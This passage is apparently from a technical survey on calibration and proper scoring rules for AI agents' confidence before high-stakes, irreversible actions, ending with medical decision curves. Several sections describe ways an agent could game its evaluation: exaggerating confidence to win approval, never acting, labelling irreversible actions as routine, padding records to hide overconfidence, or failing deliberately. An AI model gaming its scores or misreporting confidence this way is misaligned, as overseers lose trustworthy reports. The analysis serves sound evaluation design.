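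Analysts must also be able to identify the groups before they know the outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of two cities, one with an 80% chance of rain each day and the other with a 20% chance. The number of rainy days in each city almost exactly matches the forecasts. The mayor of the wet city complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but had far gloomier forecasts. Her complaint is unreasonable because nobody could have picked out those days in advance. Similarly, no forecaster could be calibrated on "the actions that turned out to be disasters", since all of them were mistakes. Analysts therefore have to set the stakes of a decision beforehand, based on what could go wrong.

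Calibration can also fall short when every decision has the same payoffs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions remotely with the help of a model. The model's probabilities may be calibrated given the photograph, but the doctor has also spoken to the patient. If the conversation revealed something relevant, relying on the model's probability can lead to a worse decision than using everything the doctor knows. The paper concludes that calibration directly makes a forecast trustworthy only if the decision-maker has no relevant information beyond what the model had. The best forecasts would also be multicalibrated with respect to the doctor's information. An agent's knowledge that an action is irreversible is also relevant information if irreversible actions go wrong more often than the agent's confidence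 suggests.

### What a small error does at high stakes

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much harm a given error does. Hu and Wu define the calibration fixed decision loss as the decision loss for one decision, and the calibration decision loss as the largest such loss over all possible decisions.

For a choice between acting and abstaining, the fixed decision loss has a simple form. Let *t* = *L*/(*L* + *G*) be the threshold, and suppose the agent states *p* but is right with frequency *q*. If *p* and *q* are on the same side of *t*, the agent makes the right choice anyway and the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is

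(G + L) × |q − t|.

An agent that states 99.95% confidence and is right 99% of the time is overconfident by 0.95 percentage points, which most people would call excellent calibration. The table shows the results of acting when a correct action gains 1 and an error loses 1, 99 or 999.

| | L = 1 | L = 99 | L = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Payoff the agent expects | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
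| Payoff it gets | 0.98 | 0 | −9 |
| Decision loss | 0 | 0 | 9 |

At the highest stakes, the agent expects to gain half a unit per action on average, but it loses nine because it makes one error in every 100 actions, not the one in 2,000 it expects.

This example is consistent with the theoretical guarantees about ECE, which scale with the range of payoffs. Gopalan and Hu explain that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the calibration decision loss is between the square of ECE and twice ECE. Hu and Wu say that this restriction is only for normalisation, because multiplying the payoffs by a constant multiplies the loss by the same constant. Here the payoffs run from −999 to 1, a range of 1,000, so the upper limit becomes 2,000 times ECE, or half that for a simple choice between acting and abstaining. The ECE among these decisions is 0.0095, which gives a limit of 9.5, close to the actual loss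 of 9. For this limit to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the agent would need an ECE of 0.0001 on its highest-stakes decisions.

The harm also depends on where the forecasts lie. Gopalan and Hu compare two forecasters with the same ECE. One always states 50% for an event that happens 51% of the time. The other's forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range, each one percentage point too high. On the 0-to-1 scale, the worst decision loss is 0.02 for the first forecaster and only about 0.0001 for the second, because few of the second forecaster's errors put a forecast on the wrong side of any one threshold. Confident agents are likely to resemble the first forecaster when the stakes are high. Both the thresholds for irreversible actions and the probabilities a confident agent states are close to 100%, so many of its forecasts may be just on the wrong side.

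Some newer measures of calibration barely change when the forecasts change slightly. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, show why that can mislead a decision-maker. For example, a forecaster might state a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a constant 50% forecast that would be perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the stated chance of rain exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and never have it when it rains.

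Hartline and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts, which blurs tiny differences. If the original forecasts were within a distance ε of calibration, the worst decision loss is then on the order of √ε, and no method that adjusts each forecast separately can do fundamentally better. With ε = 0.0001 and a payoff range of 1,000, the loss could be around 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so even this guarantee is weak at very high stakes.

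### Calibration for a particular decision

A decision-maker may not need full calibration, since errors that never change a decision do no harm. Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into decision calibration. They pick a set of loss functions and the decision rules that follow from them, and require the loss a user would predict from the forecasts to match the user's actual loss.

For an agent with one threshold, it is enough to check two groups of cases, those in which it would act and those in which it would abstain. In each group, the average stated probability must equal the frequency of being right. In the 99.95% example, this check would show that the agent's actions go wrong twenty times as often as stated.

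Decision calibration reduces the data needed by much more when there are many possible outcomes. A model that classifies skin lesions gives a probability for every condition. The number of possible sets of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so checking each set takes an impractical amount of data. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration needs far less data if users choose among a limited number of actions. Their correction led to better decisions than existing methods on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

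Decision calibration misses some errors. Suppose the threshold for acting is 90%, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9. In half of cases the agent states 91% confidence and is always right, and in the other half it states 97% and is right 88% of the time. It acts in every case, and both its average confidence and its success rate are 94%. The agent correctly expects an average payoff of 0.4. It could earn 0.5 by abstaining whenever it states 97%, but the decision-calibration check would not reveal this.

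Decision calibration alone does not solve the problem of varying stakes either. A forecaster can satisfy it for both a low-stakes and a high-stakes decision if both apply to the same pool of cases. But an agent faces high-stakes decisions only in certain cases, and those may be the ones in which it is overconfident. Zhao and colleagues note that decision rules that depend directly on the features of a case require tools such as multicalibration. A natural way to combine the two is to apply decision calibration separately at each stakes level, using that level's threshold. This would test only whether the agent is right as often as it claims among the actions it would take at that level.

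Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that most of these results also require losses to be proportional to the quantity being forecast, which excludes many risk-averse users. This is not a problem when an action is simply right or wrong, because the user can express *G* and *L* in terms of satisfaction instead of money. It is a problem when the forecast is of an average amount of damage. A certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same average, but a cautious user would treat them very differently, so the forecast has to describe how likely each amount of damage is.

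Describing every possible amount can take an enormous number of quantities, and Tang and colleagues prove that the data needed even to check decision calibration grows with that number. They avoid this problem by assuming that users become gradually more likely to choose an action as its predicted loss falls, instead of switching abruptly at a threshold. This assumption may describe people well, but it excludes strict rules, such as one against deleting a database below 99.9% confidence.

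### The case for averages

The case so far for looking closely at high-stakes decisions depends on someone knowing which decisions those are and how much is at stake, and often nobody does. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that supplies the same medical model to many clinics. The clinics offer different treatments and weigh errors differently, and each clinic's priorities change as new treatments become available, so the company can't tune the model to all of them. The developer of a general-purpose agent is in the same position, because deleting a folder may be harmless for one user and a disaster for another.

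*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters who don't know their users' payoffs, and shows that a forecaster can score well on one measure and still serve some users badly. In the paper's example, an event happens half the time. One forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.20. Another always states 50% and gets a worse score of 0.25. A user can bet either way. A bet that the event will happen wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet against it wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. This user earns 0.3 per round by following the first forecaster and 0.4 by following the second.

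The problem is that the forecaster is overconfident. If the forecaster stated 80% and 20% instead, the user would always bet on the event, since any probability above 10% justifies the bet, and would earn 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same kind of reversal can occur with any single bounded proper scoring rule, so a score designed for one user's stakes may be a poor guide for another user. Calibration still gives every user some protection. When payoffs are between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts instead of always using the base rate loses at most four times the calibration error.

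U-calibration error is the largest loss of this kind over all users with bounded payoffs. It is easier to keep low than ECE when a forecaster predicts events one after another, with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. But the base rate is an easy standard to meet. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster states 25% when the event never happens and 75% when it always does. No user would do better with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. Someone who needs 80% confidence before acting would still never act, and would miss every opportunity.

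Hu and Wu therefore designed a method that controls the full calibration decision loss. After *T* forecasts, its average loss for every user at once is at most about 1/√T on the 0-to-1 scale, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. This is a strong guarantee for a busy service with modest stakes. When payoffs span 1,000 units, the bound becomes 1,000/√T. Reducing it to one unit per decision then takes about a million forecasts, far more than an agent that takes a few irreversible actions a month will ever make.

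The other strong argument for averages is that they draw on more data. An agent's routine decisions soon produce thousands of outcomes, enough to measure small gaps between confidence and accuracy precisely, but it may make only a few dozen irreversible decisions. An apparent calibration error at high stakes could therefore easily be chance, and adjusting the agent's confidence to correct it could make calibration worse. If there is no reason to think that calibration errors depend on the stakes, the pooled figure is probably the better guide to both kinds of decision.

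These arguments are weaker against checking calibration within groups than against fixing a set of weights. A developer doesn't need to know a user's *L* to check whether an agent is equally well calibrated on deletions, payments and drafts. Grouping actions by type, or by whether the agent can undo them, captures much of the variation in stakes and lets users set their own thresholds. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups yields forecasts that serve a wide range of users about as well as the best rules in a benchmark set. Unknown costs are therefore a reason to avoid tuning an agent to one set of stakes, but they don't justify looking only at the pooled average.

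### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Until an agent has enough data at each level, it has to decide how far to trust forecasts that might be slightly wrong. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) proposes choosing the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, given a known limit on the calibration error. Worst-case regret is the most that the decision-maker could lose compared with using another threshold. The chosen threshold differs from the usual one when the two kinds of mistake cause sufficiently unequal losses.

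In the 99.95% example, if the true frequency could be up to one percentage point away from the stated one, it lies between 98.95% and 100%. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 999, acting could lose as much as 9.5 on average, while abstaining gives up at most 1, so the cautious choice is to abstain. Abstaining would still be the cautious choice if the agent stated 100%, because acting could then lose 9 on average. The margin of error would have to be below 0.2 percentage points before any stated confidence justified acting. When gains and losses are equal, however, errors in either direction do similar harm, and the threshold stays at 50%.

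*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general approach, between taking forecasts at face value and ignoring them to prepare for the worst outcome. The decision-maker considers every pattern of true frequencies consistent with what it knows about the forecasts' calibration, then picks the rule with the highest expected payoff under the least favourable pattern.

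As the calibration guarantee gets stronger, caution disappears abruptly rather than gradually. If we know only that the forecasts are decision-calibrated for the decision in question, the most cautious rule is to trust them, because no other rule has a better worst case. Stronger forms of calibration don't change that. This is why the agent in the earlier example should act when it states 97%, even though it would in fact do better to abstain.

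Suppose an analyst has sorted the forecasts into groups and confirmed only that the average forecast in each group matches the frequency of the event. Kiyani and colleagues show that a cautious decision-maker should then treat every forecast in a group as if it were the group's average. This is a problem for ECE as it is usually reported, with wide groups. With ten equal groups, the top one covers everything from 90% to 100%. If forecasts in that group average 98% and the agent is right 98% of the time, the measured error is zero. But a cautious agent that states 99.95% should act as though it had stated 98%, which is far below a threshold of 99.9%. Even a perfect ECE measured with such wide groups therefore gives no support for acting at that threshold.

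Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on real data about bicycle hire and California house prices. The rule chose among three levels of capacity for bicycles and three levels of investment for houses. When new data resembled the old, caution reduced the average payoff by 2% for bicycles and 4% for houses. When they altered the outcomes to hurt a decision-maker who trusted the forecasts, while still satisfying the known calibration guarantee, the cautious rule earned 5% and 7% more.

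Those stakes were mild, and the payoffs were the same in every case. If stakes vary and only the average calibration is known, in the worst case as many errors as possible fall on the high-stakes decisions, and the cautious rule may forbid all of those decisions. An agent with some evidence about its own reliability can do better by weighing the possibilities. In the 99.95% example, acting on average gains 0.5 if the stated probability is correct and loses 9 if the true frequency is 99%. If the agent considers only these two possibilities, it should act when it is more than about 95% sure that its stated probability is correct.

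## How can a score weight the stakes and still reward honest probabilities?

An agent can judge how far to trust its own probabilities only if someone scores its earlier ones. The Brier score is a natural choice because it rewards honesty, but it counts every decision equally. In the thousand-decision example, removing a 19-point overconfidence about irreversible actions improved the score by less than 0.0004. The obvious remedy is to make errors count more when the stakes are high. Some ways of doing this still reward honest probabilities, but others reward the agent for misstating its beliefs.

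An evaluator can weight the stakes in two ways. Case weights make some decisions count more, so that deleting a database might count ten times as much as drafting an email. Threshold weights make some parts of the probability scale count more, so that confusing 99% with 99.9% is penalized more than confusing 50% with 60%.

### Weighting the thresholds

Take a user who acts whenever the agent's stated probability *p* is above a threshold *t*. Let *y* be 1 if acting is right and 0 if it is not. A simple score for this user, apart from exact ties, is

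S_t(p, y) = 2t if p > t and y = 0 (a wrong action),
S_t(p, y) = 2(1 − t) if p < t and y = 1 (a missed opportunity),

and zero otherwise. If *t* is the action threshold L/(L + G), the two penalties are in the ratio of *L* to *G*. The score is then the user's own loss, rescaled so that the penalties add up to 2. With *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, a wrong action scores 1.98 and a missed opportunity 0.02.

These lopsided penalties don't reward dishonesty, because the threshold matches them. If the agent is right with frequency *q*, acting has the lower expected penalty exactly when *q* is above *t*, which is also when an honest report leads to action. An agent could gain by lying if the user acted on any report above 50% but set the penalty at 9 for a wrong action and 1 for a missed opportunity. An honest report of 80% would then lead to action, with an expected penalty of 1.8, while a report below 50%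 would lead the user to abstain, with an expected penalty of 0.8.

A score with all its weight on one threshold is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting the true probability always earns the best expected score, but so does reporting any other number on the same side of the threshold. At a threshold of 99%, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time gets the same score whether it states 99.1% or 100%, so someone who needs 99.9% confidence before acting could not rely on its answer. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example at a threshold of 50%. When one source gives a claim a 30% chance and another gives it 80%, common formulas for combining them give anything from 55% to 86%, yet four of these formulas lead to the same decision. Net benefit, a measure from medicine, also judges forecasts at one threshold at a time.

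The remedy is to spread the weight over many thresholds. The statistician Mark Schervish studied the general form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the simple scores above:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_t(p, y) h(t) dt,

where *h(t)*, which is never negative, is the weight on threshold *t*. If *h* is positive across the whole scale, the score is strictly proper. With equal weight everywhere, an agent that states *p* and is wrong collects the penalty 2t at every threshold below *p*, and these add up to p². If it is right, it collects 2(1 − t) at every threshold above *p*, which adds up to (1 − p)². These are the two halves of the Brier score.

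*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) points out that two scores with the same weight function are the same score. An evaluator can therefore choose a score by choosing *h*. For decisions with known payoffs, the natural *h(t)* is the frequency of decisions with threshold *t*, multiplied by (G + L)/2 to undo the rescaling. If *G* is always 1, that multiplier is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 500 at 99.9%. The Brier score's equal weights are suitable when decisions with high thresholds are much rarer than decisions with a threshold of 50%, or have much smaller payoffs than *G* = 1 implies.

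A convenient set of choices is the Beta family, in which *h(t)* is proportional to

tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹.

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives the Brier score. Setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score, which penalises an agent by −log p when it is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. Raising *a* moves the weight towards high thresholds. With *a* = 99 and *b* = 1, thresholds above 99% carry 63% of the weight, compared with 1% in the Brier score. The table shows how much an overconfident report raises an agent's expected penalty under each score, compared with an honest one.

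| Score | States 60%, right 50% | States 99.9%, right 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.00008 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0204 | 0.0141 |
| Beta, a = 99, b = 1 | almost 0 | 0.0055 |

The Brier score penalizes the error near 50% more than 100 times as heavily as the error near certainty, even though the agent near certainty makes ten times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies. The logarithmic score penalizes the two errors similarly. The last score gives almost no penalty for the error near 50%, so it would be a poor choice for an agent that also makes everyday decisions.

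Under the logarithmic score, one wrong forecast made with 100% confidence makes the average penalty infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that this happened to the Korean solar-flare forecasts described earlier, which narrowly beat those from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score but scored infinity on the logarithmic score, against 0.587 for Dublin. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a stated probability of zero for an extremely improbable event as an unforgivable error. A very heavy penalty for claiming certainty is easier to defend when an agent is about to do permanent damage, but an infinite one makes every other forecast irrelevant.

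An evaluator who can't choose one weight function can plot the average of S_t at every threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score, and so for every user. The American solar-flare forecasts beat the Korean ones in this way. When two curves cross, the choice depends on which thresholds matter to the user, and for irreversible actions those are at the far right of the plot.

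### Weighting the decisions

A simpler method is to multiply each decision's Brier penalty by a positive case weight. This scales the expected penalty by the same factor whatever probability the agent states, so stating the honest probability still minimizes it. The weight can depend on anything known when the agent states its probability, such as the type of action, the value of the data at risk, or whether a backup exists.

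In the thousand-decision example, weighting each decision by the harm of an error raises the agent's Brier score to 0.194. An agent that honestly stated 80% before the irreversible actions would score 0.159. The weights make this difference about 100 times as large. But the weighted score depends almost entirely on ten outcomes, so luck affects it far more.

The weight must be fixed before the outcome, and it must not depend on the agent's report. Suppose an evaluator counts a decision ten times if the agent states at least 95%, reasoning that confident errors are the dangerous ones. An agent that is right 96% of the time expects a penalty of 0.384 if it states 96%, but only 0.039 if it states 94.9%. An agent that classifies its own actions can similarly lower its penalty by labeling an irreversible action as routine. The evaluator should therefore set the stakes without using the agent's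 reports.

### Weighting by what happened

It is tempting to wait until the results are in and then count the disasters more heavily. Suppose a decision gets weight *w* if the action turns out to be wrong and weight 1 if it turns out to be right. The expected Brier penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + w(1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the best report:

1 − p = w(1 − q) / [w(1 − q) + q].

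If the true chance of harm is 5% and cases of harm count ten times as much as other cases, the agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating a 34.5% chance of harm (0.5/1.45). The expected penalty is 0.328 for this exaggerated figure and 0.454 for an honest 5%. The weighting multiplies the odds of harm by ten, from 1:19 to 10:19.

A user who knew the exact weight could recover the agent's true probability by dividing the stated odds of error by ten. A user who didn't make this correction would count the stakes twice, once in the stated probability and again in the threshold for acting. Suppose a wrong action loses ten times what a right one gains, so that the threshold is 90.9%. An agent that is 95% sure should act, but this score leads it to state 65.5%. It would have to be 99% sure before it stated 90.9%, so it would behave as though errors were 100 times as bad as successes are good.

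The same thing happens with other scores. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain a general result by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan about forecasts that assign a probability to every possible value of a quantity. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying its honest probabilities by that weight and rescaling them to add up to one. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, describe a weighted logarithmic score that economists proposed in 2007 and that turned out to have this fault.

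An evaluator who looks only at disasters uses an extreme version of such weights that gives all other outcomes zero weight. Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. Another always forecasts the long-run average of zero. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

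| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on extreme outcomes, even though it is by far the worst overall. An outcome is usually extreme partly because its unpredictable part was unusually large. For example, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, slightly closer to 2. The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable, and it disappeared in the simulations when the predictable part was large enough.

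People sometimes judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the scientists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court cleared them in 2015. Incident reviews of AI agents carry the same risk. If investigators look only at actions that did harm, an agent that predicted harm every time would get a perfect record, even if its predictions were useless.

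For quantities such as the amount of damage, an evaluator can emphasise extremes and still reward honest probabilities by weighting questions instead of outcomes. The evaluator asks how likely the damage is to exceed each possible amount, gives every answer a Brier score, and puts more weight on the questions about large amounts. Every question gets a score whether or not a disaster occurs. Forecasters of extreme weather also use scores of this kind. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster regained the lead under such a score, with 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575 (lower is better).

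Researchers disagree about how much weighted scores add. Lerch and colleagues found that they were generally no better than unweighted scores at detecting which of two forecasters was better, and sometimes much worse, because unweighted scores use more of the data. Holzmann and Klar reply that these tests compared forecasters who did not differ in the relevant way. Weighted scores are useful when one forecaster is better in the region that matters and worse elsewhere. For example, one agent may be well calibrated about email but not about deletion, and another the reverse. An unweighted score would often rank the first agent higher, even though the second is better suited to a job that involves deleting things.

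### When the agent decides what gets scored

A weather forecaster gets a score every day and cannot change the weather, but an agent's stated probability often determines whether it acts. If it doesn't act, nobody may learn whether acting would have been right. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that a standard proper score does not produce truthful reports when only the chosen action's outcome can be scored.

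For example, suppose an agent acts when it states at least 90%, and gets a Brier penalty only when it acts. If abstaining has no penalty, the agent can get a perfect score by never acting. The evaluator might instead set a penalty of 0.25 for abstaining, which is the Brier penalty for stating 50%. An agent that is right 80% of the time would then get 0.25 for being honest, but an average penalty of only 0.17 for stating 90% and acting. Any agent whose true probability is between 70% and 90% has the same reason to exaggerate.

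*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem, including an exact solution in which the decision-maker commits to choosing every option with some probability, whatever the forecast, and scales up the scores of the options it rarely chooses. If an agent carried out 1% of the deletions it considered unwise, each of those outcomes would count 100 times. Such random choices may be tolerable for showing advertisements but not for destroying data. A safer approach is to score every stated probability, including those that lead the agent to abstain. This is possible when someone can find out afterwards whether acting would have been right, for example by asking the data's owner.

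Scoring every report still isn't enough to keep reports honest if the agent also gains from being allowed to act. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies human experts in this position and notes that earlier work assumed the experts had no interest in the decision. Lovén and colleagues analyse an agent that gets a Brier score for its reports plus a reward whenever it states enough confidence to get approval. If its true probability *q* is below the approval threshold *t*, exaggerating is its best strategy whenever the reward exceeds (t − q)², measured in the same units as the Brier score.

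This makes high thresholds especially easy to cheat. Under the Brier score, exaggerating from 50% to 60% adds 0.01 to the agent's expected penalty, but exaggerating from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.00008, so a tiny reward for acting is enough to make it worthwhile. The second exaggeration adds 0.014 under the logarithmic score, or 0.08 if the evaluator keeps the Brier score but multiplies it by a stakes weight of 999. Both approaches can make exaggeration less attractive, but the agent still gains by exaggerating if the reward for acting is large enough.

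*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead uses zero-sum competition between several forecasters. A forecaster can raise its score by being more accurate than a rival who misstates the value of an option. This requires real rivals, and copies of the same model might share the same errors.

### Scoring a whole task

An agent's chance of success changes as it works through a long task. A common way to score a trajectory, the full sequence of steps on one task, is to reduce the agent's stated probabilities to one number, such as their average or minimum, and score that. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows that this can penalise honesty. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% at the first step and then becomes either 70% or 30%. If the evaluator scores the average, an honest agent whose chance has risen to 70% is scored as if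 it had stated 60%. To bring the average up to 70%, it would then have to state 90%. If the evaluator scores the minimum, the agent can do better by stating 100% at the first step.

Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, scores every step. At step *k*, the agent states the probability *pₖ* that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The score is

TPS = Σ vₖ S(pₖ, y),

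where *S* is a strictly proper score, *y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the weights *vₖ* are positive numbers that the evaluator fixes in advance. Raghu and colleagues define *S* so that higher is better. Their main theorem is that the agent gets the best expected score only by stating its true chance of success at every step. The proof considers each step separately. Given the history up to that point, the honest probability has the best expected score, and adding up the steps with positive weights preserves this. It doesn't matter that all the forecasts concern the same outcome or depend on one another.

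The default weights favour early steps, where an error can still affect every later step. On a four-step task they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An evaluator could instead put most weight on the step before an irreversible action, if the task's design determines when that step comes. The agent must not be able to move the weight away from the steps where it is least reliable.

In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues scaled the weights to each run's actual length, and they note that the theorem then applies only among runs of equal length. Across runs of different lengths, a step's weight can depend on the outcome. For example, if successful runs take four steps and failed runs take nine, the first step has a weight of 0.4 in a success and 0.2 in a failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success then gets its best expected score by reporting 67% at the first step. Fixing the weights by step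 number, whatever the run's length, would avoid this.

The theorem also assumes the agent's behaviour is fixed. An agent that cared only about this score could fail deliberately, state a 0% chance of success every time, and be perfectly right. So the score can be used to check an agent's confidence, but it can't be the agent's only goal.

Many runs stop before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. The exact version of the score requires an estimate of the chance that a stopped run would have succeeded, which the evaluator might get by continuing the run many times from the same point. It uses that chance to average the success and failure scores, so honest reporting remains optimal for the steps that took place. A simpler version counts every unfinished run as a failure, so the best report is the probability that the run will succeed before it is stopped. If a task has a 60% chance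 of eventual success, but a third of the successes would come too late, the agent should state 40%.

Both versions assume that the reason a run stopped gives no further information about its outcome, as when every run has the same fixed step limit. The assumption fails when a monitor stops an agent that seems about to do something harmful. An evaluator of irreversible actions would most like to score these interrupted runs.

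Raghu and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. On 201 completed runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the agent mostly stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence but succeeded only 44% of the time. A standard recalibration method lowered those figures to 33%, 34% and 47%, respectively. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The trajectory score rose from −6.35 to −0.68 in its logarithmic form and from −0.54 to −0.24 in its Brier form. Always stating the 44% base rate would have scored −0.69 and −0.25, so even the corrected confidence barely helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

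The test of unfinished runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 500 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit of 30 steps. The researchers excluded the other 192 because the agent had produced output that the software couldn't read, which is also a sign of trouble. Finished runs took about ten steps on average, yet the agent was almost equally confident in finished and unfinished runs. Counting the unfinished runs as failures raised the average logarithmic score from −0.82 to −0.66. The score rose because the agent's recalibrated confidence was fairly low, not because the agent performed better. The same change lowered the score of a different confidence signal, which was usually above 50%, by 2.07 points.

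These experiments used one model and one way of running it, and they show more about scores than about agents. The trajectory score treats all failures alike, so an agent that fails to find a product loses as much as one that orders 1,000 of them by mistake. An evaluator could weight each task by its stakes. The choice of *S* matters too. One version in the experiments uses the Beta family with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, which puts less than 0.05% of its weight on thresholds above 90%, so it would be a very poor test of confidence before irreversible actions.

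### Do calibration measures reward honesty?

Calibration measures such as ECE are not proper scores, and an agent can improve its score on them by lying. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who faces a series of fair coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. Suppose there are ten of each, and seven of the coins land heads. An honest forecaster states 50% for every coin and has an ECE of 0.067 through bad luck. A dishonest one also states 50% for four of the events that certainly won't happen. Seven of the fourteen events given 50% then happen, so ECE falls to zero.

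An agent could use the same trick to hide overconfidence at high stakes. Suppose it states 99% before ten irreversible actions and gets two of them wrong. If it also states 99% for 190 routine actions that are certain to succeed, it is right in 198 of 200 cases, which is exactly 99%. Measuring calibration separately at each level of stakes would expose this, but the agent could still use the trick among actions with similar stakes.

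Better measures only partly solve the problem. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, say that most calibration measures give a forecaster who knows the true probabilities a reason to misstate them. They prove that for any measure that gives accurate forecasts a low error and limits the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts, there are situations in which an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, while a dishonest one's grows only with the square root of that number.

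Those situations depend on true probabilities falling exactly at someone's threshold. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random. Their measure, subsampled step calibration, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes for all forecasts below a cutoff, using the cutoff that gives the largest total. It then averages that total over random subsets of the forecasts, which makes it harder to cancel one error with another. Under this measure, honest forecasts score within a modest factor of the best possible, and people who act on the forecasts are still protected.

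Gokul and colleagues prove that if a calibration measure reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones, it cannot make honesty exactly optimal for a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast. But they show that the possible gain from lying can be made extremely small by subtracting an allowance for chance errors from an existing measure and then adding a small amount of the Brier score.

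A calibration measure can remove any incentive to misreport probabilities when the forecaster gets no feedback between forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents one such measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, for forecasts evaluated as a single batch. An evaluator could use it by collecting an agent's probabilities for a set of test decisions before revealing any outcomes. An agent at work usually sees the results of its earlier actions, so its everyday record doesn't meet the no-feedback condition.

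## What has medicine learned from weighing errors by their harm?

Doctors often act on a probability when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Missing a serious infection can kill a patient, while unnecessary antibiotics usually do little damage. Medical researchers have developed ways to judge predictions by the harm their errors do. Their main method scores the decisions that follow from a prediction, using the probability at which a doctor would act as the threshold.

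### The treatment threshold and net benefit

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced a treatment threshold in 1975. Under it, a doctor treats when the probability of disease, *p*, exceeds the now-or-never threshold L/(L + G), where *G* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *L* is the harm of treating a healthy one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing first. Testing is the best choice over a middle range of probabilities, as asking was for the agent that could ask before deleting a database.

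The thresholds at either end of that range allow for tests that make mistakes and carry risks of their own. Suppose *G* is 9 and *L* is 1, so the treatment threshold is 10%. A test detects 90% of cases, wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients, and does 0.05 of harm to everyone who takes it. Testing first is worth

0.9p × 9 − 0.2(1 − p) − 0.05.

Testing is better than doing nothing when the probability of disease, *p*, is above 3%, and better than treating at once when *p* is below 44%. A doctor who is 30% sure of the disease is well past the treatment threshold but should still test.

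Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the same threshold to evaluate prediction models. They wanted a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data on which researchers were already testing the model. For a group of *n* patients, let *TP* be the number of sick patients the model would treat (true positives) and *FP* the number of healthy ones (false positives). The net benefit at threshold *t* is

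NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals L/G, so it converts unnecessary treatments into the same units as successful ones. Suppose doctors using a model with a threshold of 10% would treat 80 sick patients and 200 healthy ones out of 1,000. The model's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.058. This is as good as treating about 58 sick patients in every 1,000 and no healthy ones.

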